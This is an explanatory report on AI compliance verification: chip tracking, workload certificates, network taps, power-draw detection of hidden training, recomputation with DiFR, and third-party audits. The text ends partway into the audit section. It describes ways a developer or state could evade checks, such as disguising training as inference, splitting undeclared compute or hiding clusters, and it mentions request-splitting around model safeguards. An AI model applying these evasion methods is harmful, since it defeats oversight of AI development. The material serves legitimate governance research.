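# How technical verification, audits, whistleblowing and national intelligence combine in AI compliance regimes

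## What a compliance regime has to check

An AI compliance regime is a set of arrangements for finding out whether the developers of advanced AI, or the states that host them, keep the rules they have accepted. Without checks, such rules achieve little, because anyone who is cautious alone is at a disadvantage. A company that delays a product for safety tests loses ground to a competitor that skips them, and a state that restrains its own AI industry gains little if a rival promises to do the same but doesn't. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying, and notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on it.

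### Chips, models and declarations

An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that performs the calculations of AI systems efficiently. A cluster is a set of connected servers that contain AI chips, and a data center is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Compute means computing power, or the amount of calculation a job uses. Training produces an AI model from data, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that define the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A risk evaluation tests whether a model could cause or assist serious harm, for example by making weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.

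Most proposals for checking rules on AI start from the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, compares the resources that go into an AI system and finds chips the easiest to track. Electricity and water are harder to track because they have so many other uses, and data and algorithms because they take up almost no space. High-end AI chips are specialised and bulky, and they come from few places. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. An inspector who can trace all large-scale use of AI chips to permitted activities can rule out large-scale use for forbidden ones.

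Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, a threshold they chose to track development near the frontier. The frontier was already close to hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and they acknowledge that a threshold that high may be more practical. Policing tens of AI chips would mean policing gamers too, because a hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s. A threshold in the thousands avoids this but leaves small-scale misuse outside the regime.

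The party that must show it complies is called the Prover, and the party that checks is called the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The Prover first submits a declaration of what AI chips it holds and what it used them for. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the declaration would include the model weights, the training code, and the data from both training and use. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, so the scheme depends on technology that lets the Verifier run tests on the material without reading it. If a Prover refused to cooperate, an AI regime could presume a violation, as nuclear inspectors have long done.

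A declaration alone settles nothing. Self-reporting, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board puts it, "does not replace the need for external oversight".

### Four ways to break a rule

Suppose a developer declares 20,000 AI chips and accepts one rule, which bars it from widely deploying a model before the model has gone through an agreed risk evaluation. The developer is sizeable but not a giant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the developer has about one in every thousand. The paper also equates 10 megawatts of data center capacity with roughly 10,000 H100s, so the developer's chips would need about 20 megawatts.

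The Verifier has to check the chips and what ran on them. Baker and colleagues give several reasons why monitoring only what the developer offers the public is not enough. Some large deployments are not public, such as a cyberattack operation or a model that does research inside the company. A dishonest developer might also recognise the Verifier's questions and treat them differently. And the Verifier can learn little from a model's answers about how the developer made it.

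Baker and colleagues derive one check from each of four possibilities for a large-scale use of AI chips. The Prover may declare the use falsely, or accurately declare a use that the rule forbids. It may also leave the use undeclared, having run it on either a declared cluster or a hidden one.

| Check | Label in Baker and colleagues | How the developer with 20,000 chips could fail it |
|---|---|---|
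| Declared uses are described truthfully | 1A | It submits a weak model for evaluation, then deploys a stronger one and declares it as the weak one |
| Declared uses obey the rule | 1B | It declares the deployment openly and hopes nobody notices that the evaluation never took place |
| Declared clusters have no undeclared uses | 2A | It serves an unevaluated model from 6,000 of its 20,000 chips and leaves that work out of the declaration |
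| No undeclared clusters exist | 2B | It serves the unevaluated model from chips at a site that it never declared |

If the developer passes all four checks, it has kept the rule. Every declared large-scale use of its chips obeys the rule, because the declaration is truthful and the use it describes is compliant. There are no undeclared large-scale uses, because none run on declared clusters and there are no undeclared clusters.

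The deduction is valid, but a Verifier is never certain of its premises. Each check gives it only some degree of confidence, and it can be no more confident in the conclusion. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier might settle for 90 percent confidence. A Prover that intends to cheat will also look for the check it is most likely to get past, so the weakest check is a fair guide to the strength of the whole regime.

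A developer could also evade the checks by splitting undeclared work between a known cluster and a hidden site. Suppose "large-scale" begins at 2,000 chips and each check uses that threshold. A developer could run 1,500 chips' worth of undeclared work at each location and pass both checks with 3,000 chips in breach. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer, with the threshold for each check set at half the regime's figure. Any split of 2,000 or more chips would then reach the 1,000-chip threshold of at least one check.

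The checks also depend on one another. To test whether declared uses obey the rule, the Verifier has to assume that the descriptions are truthful. If they are false, it may have a sound evaluation of a model that nobody is using.

Some rules do not require all four checks. A cap on how many chips a party may own requires only the search for undeclared clusters, since it does not matter what the chips do. A rule that a company must serve customers the model it advertises, and not a cheaper substitute, requires only checking that descriptions are truthful. The deployment rule in the example requires all four checks, but the Verifier does not need to confirm the details of the developer's training runs if it can establish that the chips in question were training models and not serving them to users.

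### Correct and complete

Baker and colleagues started from the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The agency checks whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it reports is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues turned correctness into a check that declared uses are described truthfully, and split completeness into two checks, one for known clusters and one for hidden ones. They also added a check that declared uses obey the rule. AI needs this check because an accurate account of what a developer trained or deployed may not show whether the model has the properties the rule requires.

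Nuclear experience suggests that checking that a declaration is complete is much harder than checking that it is correct. For two decades the IAEA concentrated in practice on declared material at declared sites, until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 exposed the flaw in this approach. The agency now tries to assess a state's nuclear activities as a whole. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both its standard safeguards and an additional protocol giving it wider access. For 61 others it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared activities. An EU statement to the agency's board in 2026 gave the same figure of 75, with 63 evaluations unfinished.

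There is reason to expect a similar imbalance with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three parts: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the agreement, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding existing chips that are already hidden. The first part corresponds to the first three checks in the table. The other two divide the search for undeclared clusters between chips that could be diverted in future and chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that the search for hidden chips fails first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, since a small facility looks like any other building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) likewise calls detecting "dark compute", its term for undeclared facilities, a critical challenge for agreements that restrict frontier AI.

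### Where the evidence comes from

A Verifier can get evidence from technical verification, audits, whistleblowing and national intelligence. Technical verification checks what the hardware did without relying on anyone's word. It uses features of the chips or devices attached to them, or repeats a declared computation on trusted machines.

In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to examine a developer's claims, systems and practices. An auditor can assess things that sensors cannot measure, such as whether the developer's staff carried out a risk evaluation competently.

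A whistleblower channel is a protected way for insiders to report violations to a Verifier or regulator. Its strength is that a large AI project typically involves hundreds of people, any of whom may know about a violation.

National intelligence is information a state collects for itself through human sources, cyber operations, intercepted signals and satellites. The state can collect it without the Prover's consent. The remote part of this work is known in arms control treaties as national technical means.

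Sources differ on which methods belong on this list. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names human-led audits, software, hardware and whistleblower protections as ways to verify what developers do, but leaves out intelligence. Baker and colleagues include intelligence but leave out audits of developers. They list six "layers" of verification: security features on the chips, network taps that record data traffic, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence. Their paper mentions financial audits only as a supplement, because the party being verified could forge the documents, and human auditors only as one possible way to run technical tests. They probably leave out developer audits because they had in mind a government determined to conceal a violation. An auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to open is of limited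 use against such a government, but considerably more useful against a company that answers to a regulator.

They use "layer" strictly, to mean a set of similar mechanisms, one for each of the four checks, so that a full layer could verify compliance without help from the others. A whistleblower programme qualifies by itself, since employees could report any kind of breach. Satellite images do not qualify, because they help mainly in the search for hidden clusters, and a Prover can build underground. Many technical proposals also cover only some of the four checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data center. The paper adopts the four checks, uses the device to look for undeclared work in a known cluster and to provide evidence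 on whether declarations are truthful, and leaves hidden clusters out of scope. In a looser sense, a layered scheme is any regime in which technical and institutional channels check the same rule, whether or not each channel covers all four checks.

### Companies and states as Provers

The same four checks apply in two quite different settings. In the domestic setting, a government checks companies. The Prover is a developer or cloud provider, the Verifier is a public authority or a body acting for it, and the law can require the company to give access to its records and premises.

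In an international regime, the Prover is a government, which has to answer for the companies on its territory, and the Verifier is a rival government or a third party such as an international agency. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of Verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the IAEA inspects on behalf of many states. A neutral agency may more easily persuade the Prover that it has not come to steal secrets, but it lacks the intelligence services of a major power.

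Domestic and international verification differ most in who can be trusted. A regulator checking a company can often rely on the chip designer or cloud provider to tell the truth about the customer. Baker and colleagues point out that a determined government could coordinate a deception involving the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user. This makes sources inside the country more valuable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes an agreement among states, predicts that whistleblowers will help international verification more than domestic programmes, because they supply information that foreign inspectors could not otherwise get.

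States also have to judge whether a government is to blame for a developer's violation, a question that hardly arises in domestic regulation. If the developer with 20,000 chips breaks an international rule, its government may have ordered the breach, tolerated it or known nothing about it. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations as a partial answer. A host government can normally be expected to notice a violation before foreigners do, so failing to report one would count against it.

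### A verified rule may still be a poor one

If the developer passes every check, the Verifier knows that no model was widely deployed before its risk evaluation, but not that the models are safe. As the rule stands, the developer could receive an alarming result, deploy the model the next morning and still comply. A better rule would require the developer to deal with the risk before deployment, though its value would still depend on the quality of the evaluation. Baker and colleagues describe existing evaluations of risks and safeguards as limited, and warn that a training compute limit or a benchmark score may not capture the harm that policymakers want to prevent.

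The reverse failure can also happen, because even a perfect evaluation is no use for a hidden model that nobody submits to it. Choosing the rule and verifying compliance with it are separate problems, and progress on one does not make up for neglect of the other.

Even a well-chosen rule becomes outdated, because chips improve and algorithms grow more efficient. A given capability needs less hardware each year, so a deployment that takes thousands of chips now may later fall below the threshold. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest and most demanding systems while societies prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually be cheap.

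## What devices and recomputation can show

Technical verification compares a declaration with the traces that computing leaves. Suppose the developer with 20,000 AI chips declares that last month half of them served an evaluated model to customers and the other half trained its successor. The Verifier could check this against signed records from the chips, the data that passed between them and the electricity they drew. It could also rerun part of the declared work on machines it trusts. Nearly all of this evidence concerns chips the Verifier already knows about.

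### Records from inside the chip

Secure boot is a hardware feature that lets a chip start only with approved firmware and an approved operating system. This software constrains everything the chip does afterwards, so a Verifier with a say in approving it can insist that it log the chip's work. If the chip also holds a private key, a secret number that the owner can neither read nor replace, it can sign each log entry, and a forged entry will lack a valid signature. Baker and colleagues call these signed entries workload certificates. A certificate could attest that a model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model wrote a particular text.

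Simpler attestations already exist. An operator can prove to outsiders that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

Confidential Computing builds on this to let two parties combine their secrets for one agreed purpose. The developer supplies its model and the Verifier supplies its test questions, both encrypted. Only a specific program on specific hardware can decrypt them, and both sides can read the program's code in advance. The hardware runs the program, then signs and releases the result, which may be only a pass or a fail. This keeps the model from the Verifier and the questions from the developer, which could otherwise prepare for them. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of Confidential Computing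 to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Certificates can rule out undeclared work only if the log is complete. The owner must be unable to switch off the logging or discard entries without leaving evidence, and the software must recognise models and data that a dishonest Prover has disguised. Baker and colleagues describe recognising disguised work as an open research problem.

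They are more worried about the security of the chips themselves, whose record they describe as mixed at best. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related features. Manufacturers can repair some firmware after a chip leaves the factory, but usually not the hardware. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A rival state may also not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it.

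*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this use of Confidential Computing among the methods that need research and development. Its main objection is that frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, and the feature did not yet work across several chips at once. But that point comes from an older report, which also mentioned Nvidia's suggestion that its next generation of chips would remove the limit.

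### Taps on the network

Chips that share a large job exchange data constantly, and a network tap records some or all of that traffic. The Verifier can then check whether the declared job would have produced it. Engineers can add taps to existing data centers, which is a major advantage over features built into chips. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap can record traffic on the links to the outside world or inside the building.

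Taps closer to the chips can reveal more but are harder to build. Recording everything that AI chips send one another would require modifying connecting hardware that is proprietary or shares a package with the chip. Baker and colleagues expect taps farther away to work better as a supplement to recomputation than as an independent guarantee. The Verifier can't use encrypted traffic unless the Prover shares the keys.

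Cankaya and colleagues tap the outer boundary, and their device records hashes as fingerprints. A hash is a short string that anyone with the same data can recompute, and it changes if the data change. The Prover stores the data, and the Verifier receives only the hashes. If the Verifier later asks about a certain hour, the Prover has to send that hour's data to a secure facility, where any substitution would produce the wrong hash. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre, so the Prover gets its own copy of everything the Verifier receives and can confirm that it contains no secrets.

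This design aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the monitored cables. It does not directly detect the work, and it relies on physical surveillance of the building to ensure that no other cable leads out. A matching hash proves only that the data are the ones the device recorded. The Verifier has to recompute the data to learn whether the declared model produced them.

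### How much work the chips did

Analog sensors measure physical effects such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Chips also report similar readings, but these pass through software that the Prover controls, whereas the Verifier can own a meter on the power cable. In compute accounting, the Verifier uses such measurements to estimate the total calculation the chips did, then subtracts the declared work. A large remainder suggests undeclared work, as does a declared job that ran more slowly than it should have.

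A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, performs about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). If the Verifier's estimate has an error of 5 percent, about 5 × 10²³ operations go unexplained, which is the output of 500 chips for the whole month. At that rate, it would take about 16 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model.

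However, a fixed percentage leaves room to hide more chips as clusters grow. For the developer with 20,000 chips, 5 percent is 1,000 chips, exactly the threshold for each check once the buffer against split violations is in place. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, it would be 10,000, enough for a large-scale violation by any definition used so far.

The 5 percent is also optimistic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could fail to exclude if the Prover wanted to hide it. The difficulty is that operations do not have a fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, none of which an outside meter can measure. The same electricity bill may therefore fit a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work. In words, their energy limit is:

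hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty in its energy cost per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest possible energy cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free, and the smaller of the two limits applies. From measurements on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that hidden work could, in the worst case, reach 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. The worst case combines assumptions that may not all hold at once, but one specific schedule they examined still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 with the tightest restrictions on the Prover and the most help for the Verifier, including the ability to repeat the declared work under known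 conditions.

If these results carried over to the cluster of 10,000 chips, the meter alone could fail to rule out undeclared work equal to the full capacity of 11,600 chips. That is more than the cluster contains, so the meter would impose no constraint. Under the strictest conditions, the figure would be 590 chips. Both figures assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. Power accounting is therefore most useful after another method has confirmed the declaration.

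### What kind of work it was

Power draw may also show whether a chip is training a model or running one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training stood out mainly at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights.

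They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A classifier trained on any three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except for one disguise, which it caught 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised that rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) had earlier trained a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records of the chips' own readings. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, it averaged about 98 percent accuracy across families of disguise but only 43 percent on the hardest. The bigger problem is that a Prover could report invented readings, which a better classifier would not fix.

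A classifier of this sort may fail against a disguise that nobody thought of. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids the need to anticipate disguises. It uses recordings of only the declared work and raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. On one H200, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

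One alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but if the rate held, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would generate about 27,000 false alarms a day. A real system would need a much stricter rule for raising alarms, or would have to combine readings from many chips. The method also depends on the original recording. When Kimpson left declared idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, so the Verifier would at least know that something was wrong. A recording contaminated with training could make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

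A probe on every chip would be expensive, and a meter for the whole building may be enough for some purposes. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the facility's power draw rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model under this disguise took between 93 and 267 percent more compute. The detector has not yet been tested at a real facility, and other loads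 with a similar rhythm can set it off.

All this helps with a rule against training, but much less with the deployment rule that binds the developer in the example. Serving a model to customers is inference whether or not the model has been evaluated. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between development and deployment too coarse to complete any of the four checks. The Verifier needs the computation itself to establish which model was running.

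### Repeating a random sample

Recomputing all the declared work would take a second cluster as large as the first, so the Verifier recomputes only a sample. The Prover first commits to a complete record of its work, for example through hashes, and the Verifier then chooses segments at random. The order matters because a Prover that knew the sample in advance would need to be honest only about those segments.

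Suppose a share f of the segments is false. The chance that one randomly chosen segment is genuine is 1 − f, and the chance that k of them are all genuine is (1 − f)ᵏ. The Verifier therefore finds at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 2 percent of the segments are false, 150 rechecks give about a 95 percent chance of finding one. The number of rechecks needed hardly depends on the size of the record, so 150 work about as well for ten million segments as for ten thousand. But the number rises as false segments become rarer. If 0.1 percent are false, the same chance of finding one takes about 3,000 rechecks.

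The formula holds only if false segments always fail a recheck and honest ones always pass. If false segments fail only half the time, 150 rechecks have about a 78 percent chance of catching at least one when 2 percent of segments are false. If each honest segment has a 1 percent chance of failing by accident, an honest developer has a 78 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 150 rechecks.

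The rerun takes place on a trusted cluster, which consists of machines that both sides have reason to trust. In Baker and colleagues' proposal, the Verifier provides, secures and operates the chips so that it can rely on the results. The Prover controls what leaves the site. Its guards supervise the operators, search them for storage devices on the way out, and block wires and radio signals that could carry secrets. Much information can enter the facility, but only a small amount, such as a finding of compliance, can leave. The Verifier can also use the cluster to run risk evaluations on the declared model.

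The Machine Intelligence Research Institute built its plan for quick verification between rival states around this division of labour. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) calls for equipment that operators can add quickly to existing data centers. Taps would capture the evidence, and facilities with no outside network connection would recheck random samples of it. The fast chips that repeat the work would be separate from the simple devices that protect the secrets, so fewer parts could ruin the whole system on their own if compromised.

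### Reruns that do not match

A large AI model often gives different outputs when it is run twice on the same input. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can change with the number of other requests on the machine. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through one model produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to pick the most likely word every time. A Verifier that demanded identical results would therefore constantly accuse honest developers.

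DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far the results differ. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it gives every possible token a score, adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number, called a seed, determines the noise. If Prover and Verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always get the same token, and in the experiments they did more than 98 percent of the time.

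The Verifier subtracts the total for the Prover's token from the total for its own token. The gap is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens ranked first, and large if the Prover's token was never close to being chosen. The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honestly run machines. It can process a finished text in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it.

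Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a provider secretly using a 4-bit version of a model, which rounds numbers more crudely to make the model cheaper to run. On three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, with false alarms held to 1 percent. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. An alternative method, which compares compressed traces of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. However, the Prover has to save those traces as it works, and they do not prove that it chose the tokens honestly.

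A developer that declared a weak model and served a stronger one should be easier to catch than one that only rounded the numbers in its computations, although the experiments did not test such a swap and only changed settings of the same model. The sampling arithmetic also seems more favorable, because the Verifier can include more tokens in each recheck and set a stricter threshold for failure.

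The method works less well when the Prover and Verifier use different hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different types of chip, the smallest deviations in the largest model could not be distinguished from ordinary variation. They were detectable again when the Verifier used the same chips and software as the Prover. This is awkward between rival states, because a Verifier that suspects hidden flaws in the Prover's chips would rather use its own. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's chips, but the conversion brings back the variation.

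Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, could in principle replace the rerun. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

Training is harder to recheck than inference. A Prover may be able to fabricate a plausible training history, and Baker and colleagues list developing tests to detect this as one of the problems still to solve.

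The mechanisms match the four checks as follows.

| Mechanism | Declared uses are described truthfully | Declared uses obey the rule | Declared clusters have no undeclared uses | No undeclared clusters exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | Signed certificates of what ran | Confidential tests of the model | Only if the log is complete | Only if chips refuse forbidden work |
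| Network taps | Traffic fits the declared job | No | Traffic that no declared job explains | No |
| Analog sensors and compute accounting | Limited support | No | Work that no declared job explains | No |
| Recomputation on a trusted cluster | Random segments repeated | Evaluations of the declared model | No | No |

Recomputation can confirm what a developer declared but cannot reveal what the developer left out. Once inspectors have confirmed the declared work, they can look for omissions through accounting based on sensor data.

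### From laboratory to data center

Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a Prover could probably evade chip features, taps and sensors until research and infrastructure made substantial progress. They had a plausible solution on paper for every implementation problem they identified, but many of the devices did not exist or had never been tested against a serious attack. They expected external devices to suit regimes that can tolerate a fairly small share of computing going undeclared. Whistleblower programmes and other methods that rely on people would be ready sooner.

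Much of the work since then, including the DiFR and power experiments, has gone into methods of analysis. Complete systems are at an earlier stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists some claims that such technology might support. One is that a set of chips is running a specific model that passed certain evaluations, which is almost exactly what the deployment rule in the example requires.

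The startup Lucid Computing is concentrating on testing verification equipment by attacking it. The first set-up in its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* has two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real work on its clusters. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. The institute's own experts will try to defeat it, following a plan that Lucid does not get to review, and the results will be made public even if they are embarrassing. The 18-month project has published a design but no results so far.

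One of its targets is an error of at most 10 percent when estimating computation from power. On 10,000 chips, an error of that size would leave 1,000 unexplained, and accurate estimates are easier to achieve on standard benchmarks than against a Prover that is trying to hide something. Lucid Computing says that scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips is an unsolved problem and that the result will not be fit for a treaty. It also reports a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for recomputation had advanced significantly but that the security of the recomputation servers and the checks on tap installation were "not on track". Nobody had yet begun testing a recomputation system by attacking it.

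Installing the devices at scale would be a major project. Small error margins might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Provers would also want proof that a foreign device in their data center is not there for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, public designs shared by all parties, scanning the devices, and completely dismantling a random few. The Verifier would worry that the Prover might tamper with the devices, but that would usually take several people, any of whom might report it.

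### Chips that nobody declared

A power meter measures only the cable it is clamped to, and a tap records only the link it is attached to, so neither can reveal chips in a warehouse in another province. Even with better devices, the Verifier could account for every operation on the developer's 20,000 declared chips and still miss 3,000 more at a site it didn't know about.

If the Verifier has a full record of how each model on declared chips came about, a model that turns up there without any recorded training must have come from somewhere else. This indirect clue is unavailable if the model never runs on a declared chip.

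To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on tracking chips. The Verifier would track random samples from the factory to their destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. This would miss chips sold before tracking began. Building chips to block forbidden work would leave the same gap, since older chips lack the lock and someone would still have to find them.

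### What a faithful record leaves out

Even if the devices work perfectly and the developer has no hidden chips, the Verifier can confirm only that a particular evaluation ran on a particular model and produced a particular score, not that the evaluation was a good one. A test of general chemistry knowledge may be a poor measure of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and a weak set of prompts may fail to bring out an ability that the model has. Recomputation would not reveal either problem, because it would reproduce the same score. If the rule names the test in advance, the developer at least has less freedom to choose a convenient one.

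The record also does not show the developer's purpose. Training on data about dangerous pathogens could be a step towards a weapon or towards a filter that blocks questions about weapons. The code and data may make one explanation more likely, but they do not include the managers' reasons for approving the project.

Meters and recomputation are unlikely to reveal incidents after deployment. If a customer uses the model in a cyberattack, the conversation may be among the stored data, but the meters register it as ordinary inference, and a random sample of 150 segments will almost certainly miss it. If the developer discovers the attack and decides in a meeting not to report it, recomputation would not reveal that decision, because the computation was exactly as declared.

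## What third-party auditors can show

An auditor could learn of that decision by reading the minutes or talking to people who were in the meeting. Auditors can also find out much of what devices don't record, including who approved a deployment and how the company responded when something went wrong. But their evidence is limited by their access, and the company under audit usually grants that access, chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

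*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors two jobs. They verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and they evaluate its systems and practices against regulations, industry practice and the developer's own policies. For the developer with 20,000 chips, the first job would be to confirm that the agreed risk evaluation took place before deployment. The second would be to judge whether the evaluation could have found a danger if there was one.

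### An audit from start to finish

An audit begins with a contract that sets its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures such as the theft of model weights, and harms from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. A single audit may cover only some of these. Because a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the inquiry as problems emerge. The final report would list what the audit excluded and why, including any refusal of access.

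Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send it inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer would. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers all of them, including the weights. Auditors may also need versions of the model without its safeguards, to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. To audit the rest of the company's work, they need incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and an account of how the company used its chips.

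The auditors then run tests and interview staff. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own work from those that apply different methods. To confirm the work, assessors may rerun the developer's tests, which can expose coding errors or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. They may also review the design of the tests to see whether they measure the intended danger. Assessors who use their own methods might try to get past the model's safeguards as a criminal would. Interviews can help show whether staff make decisions in the way the company's written policy describes.

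The company sees a draft of the findings and can correct factual errors, and the auditors keep a record of its objections. If the company has withheld something without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. The board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Which version reaches the Verifier matters a great deal for a compliance regime, because a summary may be enough to reassure customers but too thin to support a penalty.

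Follow-up is harder than in most industries because an AI system can change within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors might examine its governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of deployed models automatically. A certificate would specify the model version and safeguards it covered, and would lapse after a material change. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

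### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside assessments so far have tested models. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have, and that assessments were one-off. Few examined a company's safety culture or risk management.

An auditor can test one model soundly and still get a wrong impression of the company. The developer in the example might submit its best-behaved product while its researchers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. It might connect the tested model to a new tool a week later, or relax a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help someone who splits the request over several. And a company with a well-defended public service may store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor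 tested. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor judges the whole company by one part of it.

To avoid such errors, they want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. The hardware matters especially for internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models for purposes such as research. If 6,000 of the company's 20,000 chips were doing work that no product or declared training run explained, its allocation records might reveal a model that it keeps to itself. The discrepancy could also come from poor bookkeeping, which would suggest that the company doesn't fully understand its own activities.

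An auditor examining safety decisions looks at who can stop a release and whether anyone ever has. Useful evidence includes release checklists, records of concerns that staff raised with managers, and exceptions to safety policy. Logs may accurately show how an evaluation ran, but the auditor can learn only from people and documents whether managers had already promised the model to a customer and made clear that the result would not matter.

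### Four levels of assurance

An audit could be three weeks of questions to a chatbot or several years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
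|---|---|---|---|---|
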